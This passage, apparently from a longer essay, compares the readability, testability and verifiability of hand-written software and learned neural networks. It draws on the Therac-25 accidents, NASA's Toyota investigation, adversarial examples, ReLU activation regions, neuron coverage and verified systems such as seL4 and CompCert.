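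AECL partly fixed the fault by turning off the flag at the end of Magnet instead of Ptime. Another variable also needed fixing because it recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line but not whether it was still there.

The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. Before treatment, a routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3, and any value other than zero made another task check the turntable. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it went back to zero, and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to line up the patient. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. AECL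 repaired the program by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it.

Both faults are easy to understand once pointed out. A reader who knew that Class3 was one byte long could deduce, without running the program, that it would skip a safety check once in every 256 passes. No one could read a fact like that from a printout of a network's weights. So far, the case supports the common view.

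### Nine months of denial

But finding these faults took much more than reading. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, its engineers called back and said it could not. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, suffered an overdose in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the problem. It modified the machines and claimed they were now at least five orders of magnitude safer. In February 1986, it sent the hospital in Yakima two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused another patient's unexplained burn. After the March accident in Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said again that the machine could not overdose a patient.

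By then AECL, the only party with the source code, had been denying the possibility for more than nine months. Its engineers seem to have argued from how the machine was supposed to work. Names and stated purposes make code readable, but a reader can easily take them as a description of what the program does. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 had also assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of its calculations.

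Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, found the first fault without the source code. After the second accident there, he worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced Malfunction 54 and worked out that it depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to go faster. An operator had to be experienced to make the correction that quickly, which helps explain why the clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before anything went wrong.

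The same bug had been causing trouble for years in another machine, the Therac-20. At a training centre in Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. After Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, heard about Tyler, he found that certain unusual ways of editing the prescription blew the fuses, and that the program contained the same bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits had cut off the beam each time, so the bug had been only a nuisance.

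Users asked AECL for the source code at a meeting in March 1987, and AECL refused. They also asked for a printed record of each treatment to help diagnose faults, and AECL's representative replied that there was not enough memory. Good records would have been useful. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused three of the six accidents (Marietta, Hamilton and the first one in Yakima), even though people wrote every instruction in the program.

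The case also makes reading code seem more useful than it usually is. Leveson and Turner say the accidents were fairly unusual in that they involved coding errors. They attribute most computer-related accidents to errors in the requirements, which reading the code would not reveal.

### What careful readers could establish

AECL eventually hired an outside consultant to inspect the parts of the code that could do the most harm. The consultant found that the code for beam shut-off, symmetry control and dose calibration was straightforward and had no path that would make these functions go wrong. The consultant also found no improper path in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, but could not say so with high confidence. According to the safety report, this was because the code was complex and used variables extensively, and time was limited. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks,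 independent of the computer, for these two functions.

Leveson and Turner doubted even the favourable half of this verdict because of how the program's tasks shared memory. But AECL still learned from the inspection which parts of the program it could not vouch for, and so where to put the interlocks. It could not vouch for them partly because time was short and partly because the code was hard to understand, and more time might have reduced both problems.

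An investigation of Toyota cars had far more resources. Drivers had complained of unintended acceleration in cars whose throttle was controlled by a computer rather than a cable from the pedal. America's road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA for help. Michael Kirsch, one of NASA's principal engineers, said the agencies had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs, including 280,000 lines of code, WardsAuto reported. At a hundred lines an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need 70 weeks just to read the code once.

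NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the engineers used tools as well as reading the code themselves. Some tools analysed the source code without running it, and another, SPIN, searched a model of the software's logic for forbidden sequences of events. The engineers also used mathematical models of the control algorithms, worked through possible electrical faults, including pairs of faults in the pedal sensors, and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference.

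In the US Department of Transportation's announcement, Kirsch said that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The agencies identified no causes beyond the known mechanical ones, sticking pedals and trapped pedals. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, went much further. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

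The investigators seem to have been more careful. On a law blog, Emison (2011) quoted a passage attributed to them, in which they called it unrealistic to try to prove that the throttle system could not cause unintended acceleration. They reportedly added that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove that a modern car's electronics and software have no errors, so the absence of proof that the system had caused unintended acceleration "does not vindicate the system". If the quotation is accurate, a team with full access, unusual skill and specialised tools could report that it had searched widely and found no cause, but could not rule one out. People who test a large learned model are often in a similar position.

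Everyone else had to decide whether to trust the people who had read the software. In a critical response, Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The throttle software was opaque to those experts simply because they had no access to it.

Commercial aviation provides the best evidence that reading can work. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which applies lessons from critical systems to AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software, meaning to show that it meets its specification and safety requirements. The methods, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing, are fairly elementary, but they are slow and expensive. Accidents are a crude measure because an aircraft has backups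 that can hide a fault, much as the Therac-20's circuits did. Even so, the record shows that people can read programs well enough to prevent a whole class of accidents if an industry is willing to pay for it.

Engineers who work this way rely on knowing how the program behaves in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". One reason, given in their other report from the same year, is that developers arrive at a model's inner workings by experiment, over a limited set of training examples. An aircraft maker that replaced a flight-control program with a network would therefore lose a method that has served it well. Most makers of ordinary software would lose less, because they never used that method nearly as carefully.

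### Recovering a reading afterwards

If a model has no readable account of its logic, people can try to construct one. One early method, LIME, approximates a model's behaviour around a single case. In Creel's example, a system diagnoses flu from a patient's records by combining hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, and doctors hesitate to trust it. LIME runs the system on cases close to the patient's, without examining its internal workings, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of the linear model show which symptoms counted most in that patient's diagnosis.

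The lender's classifier shows what a local explanation leaves out. Each extra 0.01 of debt ratio raises the probability of rejection by about five percentage points for an applicant with a ratio of 0.42, but by only about a quarter of a point for an applicant with a ratio of 0.20. Someone explaining each decision locally would tell the first applicant that debt matters enormously and the second that it hardly matters. Both statements are correct, but neither reveals the cutoff, which the lender would need to know to foresee the model's mistakes. A few more queries would reveal the cutoff when there is only one input, but nobody can query every neighbourhood when there are thousands, and a model may behave quite differently in one that no one tried.

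Other researchers try to work out what a network's units and connections do. Nothing about a network makes this impossible. A casual reader could not see the rule in the seven-number classifier, but a few lines of algebra recovered it. Whether the same can be done for a large model depends on how much of its calculation has a simple description and how much effort it takes to find that description. By the definitions used here, learned models and specified software therefore differ only in degree in how readable they are, though for the largest networks the difference is very large.

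Even a complete description of a network would leave out what each part was meant to do, which good source code makes clear. If a researcher established that one unit in the lender's network responds to self-employed applicants with old cars, they still would not know whether it should, because nobody designed the unit for a particular purpose. When a reader finds that Class3 returns to zero, the mistake is obvious, because the programmer used any nonzero value to mean that the turntable needed checking.

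That advantage depends on somebody having had a purpose in mind, not on the program being code. Creel describes genetic programming, in which a computer combines fragments from a large pool into programs, tries them on a task, and repeatedly mixes and mutates the most successful ones. The result is an ordinary program with instructions that a person can follow. But it is often long and unintuitive, and nobody intended any particular line of it, so a reader is in much the same position as with a network.

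Code written by a language model falls somewhere in between. It usually has sensible names and comments, so it looks as if someone had a purpose for each line. A programmer can check closely whether the names match what the code does, but if the programmer accepts the code unread, no person has ever understood its logic, even though anyone could inspect it. Hospitals with a Therac-25 could at least suppose that the programmer of its software had once understood it, although he left AECL in 1986 and Leveson and Turner could find out nothing about his background.

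## Does it matter that software is discrete and learned models are continuous?

An engineer who cannot read a system can still test it on some inputs and hope that it treats the inputs in between the same way. This hope is more reasonable the more smoothly the output changes with the input. Parnas thought the output changes less smoothly in software than in other engineering products, and he gave this as one reason software is less reliable.

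### No hidden surprises

In a continuous, or analog, system, small changes in the input always cause small changes in the output. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". An engineer who keeps every component within its normal operating range can use calculus to work out how the whole system will behave, and needs tests mainly to confirm that the components stay in range. In a program, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Under the lender's rule, for example, raising the debt ratio by one hundredth can turn an approval into a rejection. Parnas called this contrast with analog systems "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology".

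He thought discreteness was only part of the trouble. Before digital computers, discrete systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer circuits have vastly more, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small parts and can test each part exhaustively. Programs also have an enormous number of states, but very little repetition.

Most neural networks compute continuous functions. They multiply, add and apply continuous nonlinear functions, and none of these steps makes the output jump. Parnas's argument therefore implies that they should surprise us less than programs do, which is the opposite of the common view.

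### How steep the function is, and how far apart the tests are

Continuity is a weaker guarantee than it seems. A small enough change in a continuous function's input keeps the change in its output as small as one likes, but continuity alone does not determine how small the input change must be. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, give the example of eˣ, which is continuous but hugely amplifies errors in its input.

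A tester needs a limit on steepness. A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y|

and the smallest K for which this holds is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. The lender's classifier is steepest at its cutoff, where the probability of rejection has a slope of 20/4 = 5, so its Lipschitz constant is 5.

With such a limit, a test at one point also limits the possible error at other points. Suppose that a program and the function it should compute are both K-Lipschitz, and that the program is exactly right at x. At a distance d from x, each can have changed by at most Kd, so the program's error there is at most 2Kd. For square roots between 100 and 1,000, K is 0.05. If a tester knows that the program is no steeper than that and finds it right at 100 and 1,000, its answer at 550 could still be anywhere from about 9.1 to 32.5, while the right answer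 is about 23.5. If the program is right at all 901 whole numbers in this range, its error never exceeds 0.05 between them. With the same spacing, a function of two inputs would take about 812,000 tests, and a function of ten inputs about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so nobody can place tests close together throughout the space of pictures. Testers also seldom know a large network's Lipschitz constant. They can calculate an upper bound by multiplying the bounds for each layer, but the result grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the bound is over a million, although the true constant may be much smaller.

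A classifier also has to turn its smooth score into a label. The lender's classifier gives ratios of 0.419 and 0.421 almost the same probability, but it approves one and rejects the other. It chooses the label by a comparison, as the written rule does, so a learned classifier's decisions are discontinuous too.

### Programs as continuous functions

Continuity alone guarantees so little that even programs can have it. In *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, Demillo and Lipton (1991) proved that for any program described as a series of discrete steps from one state to the next, some smooth function on the real numbers agrees with the program on every legal state and has exactly the same complexity. They suggested that nothing in principle prevents engineers from applying classical analysis to software. This was a change of emphasis from the earlier *Social Processes and Proofs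 of Theorems and Programs*, in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis listed the absence of continuity in many real programs among their reasons for doubting formal verification.

The loan rule shows that the proof is of little use to a tester. If debt ratios come in whole hundredths, the rule approves 0.40 and rejects 0.41. A smooth curve can match the rule by staying at 0 (approve) up to 0.40 and at 1 (reject) from 0.41 onwards. But the curve must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere in between, and drawing it requires already knowing what the program does on both sides of the gap.

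A referee had objected that the real discontinuity of software is that small changes to the code can cause large changes in behaviour. De Millo and Lipton replied that this idea was vague. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, accepted their proof but thought a more natural measure could capture the referee's idea.

The referee has identified a difference between written and learned systems. If a programmer types "<" instead of ">" in the loan rule, almost every decision reverses. Changing the classifier's weight b from 20 to 20.01 only moves the cutoff from 0.42 to about 0.4198. Training depends on this smoothness to calculate how a small change in each weight will affect the results. The smoothness is less useful to someone testing a finished system, who varies the inputs, not the weights.

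Chaudhuri and colleagues looked again at changes to inputs and showed that many everyday programs are continuous in a useful sense. In sorting, for example, if each number in a list changes by at most 1, each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. The list 3, 7, 5 sorts to 3, 5, 7, while 4, 6, 6 sorts to 4, 6, 6. Sorting programs are full of branches, but a branch doesn't break continuity if both sides give the same result at the point where the program switches between them. A program for absolute values returns x for positive numbers and −x for negative ones, and both formulas give 0 when x is 0. The researchers' method checks for this match, mostly automatically, and so proves some programs continuous. The loan rule would fail this check because "approve" and "reject" are different results at 0.40.

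Other programs are continuous in one output but not another. If a map has N roads and the length of each changes by at most one metre, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N metres, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads. A program that picks the most valuable set of items within a budget can also change its choice abruptly, because a tiny rise in one price may make the best set unaffordable. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are "rarely continuous". In *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly*, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama call functions in real-world programs "infested with discontinuities". They average such a program's output over random nearby inputs, which turns sudden changes into gradual ones that numerical search methods can follow.

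*Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary on the work of Chaudhuri and colleagues, says testing works as well as it does because "programmers naturally strive toward continuity." If a program gives the right square roots of 10, 100 and 1,000, people expect it to be right in between. Three tests are too few for the Lipschitz limit to justify that confidence. The confidence seems to come from knowing how people write programs, since hardly anyone would write a separate method for the square root of 550. Testers know much less about how a training procedure may have led a model to handle pictures they did not try.

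### Where programs fail

If programs mostly behave smoothly, the inputs on which they fail should lie close together. Paul Ammann and John Knight mapped some of these failure regions in programs that students had written for an earlier experiment, as Knight (1987) reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. The programs read a list of points from an imaginary radar track. The researchers varied two inputs over a fine grid, held the rest fixed, and marked where the program gave the wrong output.

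In both of the regions the researchers show, the program failed at every grid point. But one region's area was tens of billions of times larger than the other's. On coordinates that ran from −40 to 40, the researchers could map the larger region in steps of 0.2 but needed steps of 0.000001 for the smaller. Random tests might find the fault in the larger region quickly, while a tester could come very close to the smaller one without noticing anything wrong.

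Ammann and Knight wanted to use this geometry to recover from program failures. When a check rejected an output, their system moved each radar point a very short distance in a random direction and ran the same program again. For the fault on which they compared distances, a move of 0.1 was more likely to escape the failure region than a move of 0.001. When such a move corrects the output, reversing it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a slight change to the input can also make these hand-written programs fail.

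Adaptive random testing is based on the belief that failures cluster. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviews 140 papers on the method. In the basic version, the tester generates several random candidates, measures how far each one is from the nearest test the program has already passed, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. If the program has passed tests at 0.20 and 0.50, and the candidates are 0.45 and 0.90, the tester runs 0.90.

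According to Huang and colleagues, failing inputs more often form blocks or strips than isolated points. A mistake in a condition can produce a strip. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) cites White and Cohen's finding that such mistakes normally produce unbroken failure regions. If the loan programmer typed 0.42 instead of 0.40, the program would wrongly approve every applicant in between, the same applicants the learned classifier gets wrong. The Ariane 5 conversion also failed for every value above its limit. The Therac-25's counter is an exception, because it skipped the check only on every 256th pass.

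*Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) describes faults as "proven to occur in contiguous regions", which overstates the evidence. That evidence comes from observing particular programs, and in some evaluations of the method, researchers placed artificial failure regions in the programs. Faults often cluster, but this helps a tester only when the regions are large enough to hit.

### Small changes that fool a network

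An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) credits the first demonstrations to two groups in 2013. In one of the paper's own examples, a network recognised an ox in the original picture but labelled the altered version a traffic light.

Continuity makes these inputs easier to find. Because the network's scores change smoothly, an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to each pixel raises the score of a wrong label fastest. The attacker makes that change, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. Testers can use the same search.

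In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed that errors can lie this close even when nothing about the model is peculiar. Suppose a model labels a picture correctly but mislabels a share μ = 1% of the copies made by adding independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ = 0.1, to each of the picture's n inputs. Suppose also that the model is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. The errors then fill a half-space, which is the whole region on one side of the boundary.

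Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can affect the label. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many inputs there are. A normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the distance to the boundary must be

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise as a whole also extends in all the other directions, and its typical length is σ√n.

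| Number of inputs | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Distance as a share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 164% |
| 3,072 (32 × 32 colour picture) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 4.2% |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour picture) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 0.6% |

For a model with two input values, the nearest error is farther from the original input than a typical noisy copy is. With 150,528 input values, the model correctly handles 99% of random changes of length 38.8, but a change less than a hundredth as long will cause an error if it points in the right direction, which random tests almost never find.

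Storing the picture digitally makes the inputs discrete but does not remove the problem. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels and all the inputs have equal weight in the linear model. Someone could then cross the boundary by changing about 23,000 of the 150,528 values by one level each, provided those values have room to move in the required direction.

The calculation assumes that the noise does not change the correct label, and it measures distance in a straight line, which is not how people judge whether two pictures look alike. It also assumes a linear model, and networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several real networks. They found most of them at roughly the predicted distances, but the match was looser for individual pictures. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as miniature poodles, and from that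 rate the formula predicts the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

They also give a limit that does not require a linear model. If any classifier gets a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limit concerns the noisy copies rather than the original picture, but it holds for any shape of error region. It would also apply to a picture classifier written by hand, if it made as many mistakes in noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had already proved a similar limit, also independent of the model, for an artificial dataset.

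Engineers can easily measure a model's failure rate in random noise and use it to estimate roughly how close adversarial examples are, though not which pictures or which changes will produce them. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and found that none of them improved performance in noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed that they were ineffective.

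Small changes can also cause errors without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested a network on pictures with heavy added noise, and it classified 57% of them correctly. On compressed files of the same kind of noisy pictures, it classified only 10% correctly, although people could barely see a difference. In one case, the network went from 99% confidence in "space shuttle" to 52% confidence in "submarine". A tester who had checked only the uncompressed pictures would have had little reason to expect these errors.

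### More inputs, or a harder task?

The table keeps the error rate at 1% as the number of inputs grows, but the error rate can also fall. Suppose a picture's height and width are doubled by replacing each pixel with four identical ones. A linear model can average the four, which cancels much of their noise. The distance to the boundary doubles, and the error rate at the same noise level falls from 1% to about two in a million. The picture's length as a vector also doubles, so the model is no easier to fool even though it has four times as many inputs.

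Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general version of this for handwritten digits. Enlarging the digits does not change how robust the best possible classifier can be, provided the permitted change grows in proportion. Ordinary training still produced models that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. When the researchers trained on adversarial examples instead, the results matched the theory, so they attributed the difference to ordinary training.

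They then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 inputs, with small colour photographs, which have 3,072. Models trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without the special training. The researchers attribute this mainly to the photographs' greater variety and complexity rather than to the number of inputs.

A large number of inputs can still matter because a model may receive combinations of values unlike any in its training data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if the data occupy only a low-dimensional part of the input space, many directions lead out of it. Suppose the lender's form asks for both monthly and annual income, and in every past application one is twelve times the other. The model then has no examples of how to treat a form where the two disagree. An applicant who leaves a zero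 off one of them could get almost any decision. A programmer may also forget that case, but can add a line that rejects inconsistent forms.

Researchers had not settled the cause of adversarial examples by 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the geometry of high-dimensional spaces as a warning rather than a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. It notes that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, although some of the geometric proofs assume they are, and concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

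Effective defences have also been hard to find. In 2019, training on adversarial examples was the only one Ford and colleagues knew of whose benefits an outside group had confirmed. But this training lowered accuracy on pictures that had lost most of their contrast, from about 86% for an ordinary model to 55%.

### Models that read text

Language models take text, which a program first divides into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list). Chaudhuri and colleagues note that any program is trivially continuous in discrete inputs, because the only arbitrarily small change is no change at all. The same is true of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates smoothly from there, but users can supply only the points that correspond to tokens. A language model is therefore rather like the smooth functions in De Millo and Lipton's proof, which matter only at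 a program's legal states. Testers can't directly infer how the model will respond to the next prompt from its behavior between those points.

Suppose a model's token list has 50,000 entries and a prompt contains 20 tokens. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, and each has about a million neighbours that differ by one token. Some neighbours should get a different answer, since replacing "now" with "not" can reverse an instruction. Researchers could assume that a slight change to a picture left its correct label unchanged, but for text somebody has to decide which replacements preserve the meaning before counting a changed answer as a failure.

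The output can also change abruptly. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and when two probabilities are nearly equal, a small shift can change which token it picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may change too. Conventional programs that read text can also respond abruptly to small changes. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, may reject a whole file over one missing bracket. Although the compiler's behavior isn't continuous, programmers can foresee the rejection because the language's specification includes a written grammar.

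So the number of inputs seems to matter more than continuity, provided that the inputs vary independently. Enlarging the digits adds inputs that only repeat one another. The repeated parts of a computer circuit add states in a similar way, which is why Parnas thought engineers could cope with them. If debt ratios run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01, the lender can check both its written rule and its learned classifier completely with 201 tests each, even though the rule's output jumps and the classifier's changes smoothly. If the lender asked for twenty unrelated numbers with 201 possible values each, a complete check of either would take about 10⁴⁶ tests.

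## Can one reason about paths through a program but not through a network?

A program that treats most of its inputs alike does not need 10⁴⁶ tests. The loan rule has one branch, so it has two execution paths, one for ratios up to 0.40 and one for higher ratios. The program runs the same instructions for every applicant on a given path, so an engineer who has read the rule can check it with a few tests near the threshold instead of 201. The code of a large network has very few branches that depend on the input, which seems to rule out this kind of reasoning.

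### One test for many inputs

A single test can stand for a whole path only if the calculation on that path is simple. If a programmer writes 2x where the right formula is x², a test at x = 2 misses the fault because both formulas give 4. But if a path computes a linear function of two inputs, ax + by + c, and the right answer is also linear there, then a program that is right at three points not on one line is right everywhere on the path.

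Engineers can seldom test every path. Thirty independent two-way branches in a row give 2³⁰ paths, about a billion. Loops add more, and a fault may appear on only some passes through a loop. In the Therac-25, a counter caused the software to skip a safety check on only one pass in 256. Testers therefore aim for weaker targets. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and full branch coverage means that the tests take each branch both ways at least once. Two tests could fully cover the thirty branches if one took every branch and the other took none.

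Aviation guidance asks for more in the most critical software. Under modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the lender approves an applicant whose debt ratio is low enough and who has either a documented income or a guarantor. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Ratio low enough | Income documented | Guarantor | Right decision |
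|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 2 | no | yes | no | reject |
| 3 | yes | no | no | reject |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | approve |

Tests 1 and 2 give full branch coverage, but a program that looks for the guarantor in the wrong field and never finds one would still pass both. Test 4 reveals that fault. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so twenty conditions need at least 21, while trying every combination would take about a million. But the smaller set can miss faults. All four tests would still pass if the programmer misplaced the brackets so that anybody with a guarantor gets a loan whatever their debts.

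### Seven regions

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second, much as an "if" statement either runs its instruction or skips it.

Suppose the lender awards bonus points to customers with x thousand dollars in a savings account and y thousand in a current account. They earn a point for each thousand above the first in either account, and lose a point for each thousand by which the two together exceed three. A programmer could write:

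```
points = 0
if x > 1:      points = points + (x - 1)
if y > 1:      points = points + (y - 1)
if x + y > 3:  points = points - (x + y - 3)
```

A network with three ReLUs gives every customer the same number of points:

points = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(x + y − 3)

On a graph of x against y, the boundary of each condition is a straight line. The first line divides the graph into two regions, and the second crosses the first, making four. The other two lines cut the third into three pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. This adds three regions for a total of seven, the most that three lines can make. The eighth combination of answers cannot occur, because two balances of at most one thousand never add up to more than three thousand.

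| x > 1 | y > 1 | x + y > 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | x − 1 |
| no | yes | no | y − 1 |
| yes | yes | no | x + y − 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 − y |
| no | yes | yes | 2 − x |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The table describes the program's paths and the network's patterns of on and off units equally well. It also shows a flaw in the scheme. A customer with 5,000 dollars in savings and an empty current account earns 2 points, but if she puts 1,000 dollars into the current account, she earns only 1. An engineer could predict this from either version by working through the cases.

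The number of cases can grow very quickly in both programs and networks. In a network with two inputs, a single layer of n units gives at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, or about half a million for 1,000 units. With at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ activation patterns can occur, and further layers divide the regions again.

In one respect, a ReLU network is easier to reason about than a program. It has a fixed number of units and no open-ended loops, so a computer could in principle go through every case and finish. No method can do this for every program, because a program may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether it will. Language models also contain smooth curves, so they do not divide into exactly linear regions, but they too perform a fixed number of operations for each token.

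The cases a programmer writes usually have a meaning that people can state. "More than 1,000 dollars in savings" describes a group of customers, and somebody at the lender can say how many points they should get. A trained unit is more likely to switch on when −0.73x + 1.12y exceeds 0.41, and nobody at the lender has a view on how to score the customers who meet that condition. The cases in a program often match cases in its specification, which makes the path a useful unit for testing.

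### Coverage without branches

A network's code performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so the network's regions are not visible in it. Kexin Pei and colleagues made this point in *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a tool for testing networks. They found that one randomly chosen input could run all of a network's code while activating fewer than a tenth of its units. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, the share of units whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test.

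Wiesbrock calls this a variant of statement coverage. He also describes Sun and colleagues' version of MC/DC for networks, which tests how simple features combine into complex ones. He thinks such measures can point to systematic errors but cannot establish that the system works.

In the bonus network, a customer with 3,000 dollars in each account turns on all three units. This one test therefore achieves full neuron coverage, but it reaches only one of the seven regions, and the flaw does not appear there. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) reported that tests generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the networks' answers towards certain labels.

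Coverage is also a doubtful measure of how well testers have checked a program. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes reported in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) that larger sets of tests for Java programs had higher coverage and found more faults. Among sets of the same size, though, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with finding faults. Engineers can at least use a program's coverage to find instructions that no test has run and ask what those instructions are for, but they have no similar question to ask about a unit in a network that no test has activated.

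### Proofs about programs

Tests check only some of the paths through a program, while a proof can cover all of them. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues argued that proof would never work for useful programs. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem because others have read the proof, restated it in their own terms and used the result. Even then mathematicians can be wrong for years, and one proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found its flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would read a proof about a program, because it is long, shallow and dull. In a scenario they considered too optimistic, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", which he has to take on faith.

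They also denied that success with small algorithms would scale up. Working software is full of patches, user interfaces and error messages, and its specification may be as large as the program and change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They called these contrasts between textbook algorithms and working systems "differences in kind", which puts the important boundary between two kinds of software.

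The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra answered with a note, *A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. Later researchers gave a more useful reply by checking proofs with machines. In proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle, a small core program checks every step. People must trust the core and understand the theorem, but they don't have to read the proof.

Two systems showed that this could work beyond textbook examples. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced that they had verified seL4, the central part (or kernel) of an operating system, by proving that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and was about 200,000 lines long. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 67 in the imaginary example from 1979. The proof depended on the compiler, the hardware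 and some assembly code being correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

The other system, Xavier Leroy's CompCert, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. Xuejun Yang and colleagues, working independently, tested it and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs, and compared the results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of this work, during which they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code, including CompCert, whose errors lay outside what its proof covered. For example, it sometimes used a number too large for a 16-bit field in a machine instruction, because its model of the processor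 did not include the limit. After these errors were fixed, the researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no more wrong code. They also found none of the optimisation errors that had appeared in every other compiler.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified systems for coordinating computers over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reported 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most occurred where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that read files and send messages. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the coordination protocols that the developers had proved correct.

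This evidence refutes the prediction that nobody would verify a working system, at least for small, valuable systems. It supports another point from 1979, that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification must be informal. The proofs removed whole classes of failure, and engineers could use them to see where to look for the remaining faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that mainly tested the assumptions at those boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

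### Proofs about networks

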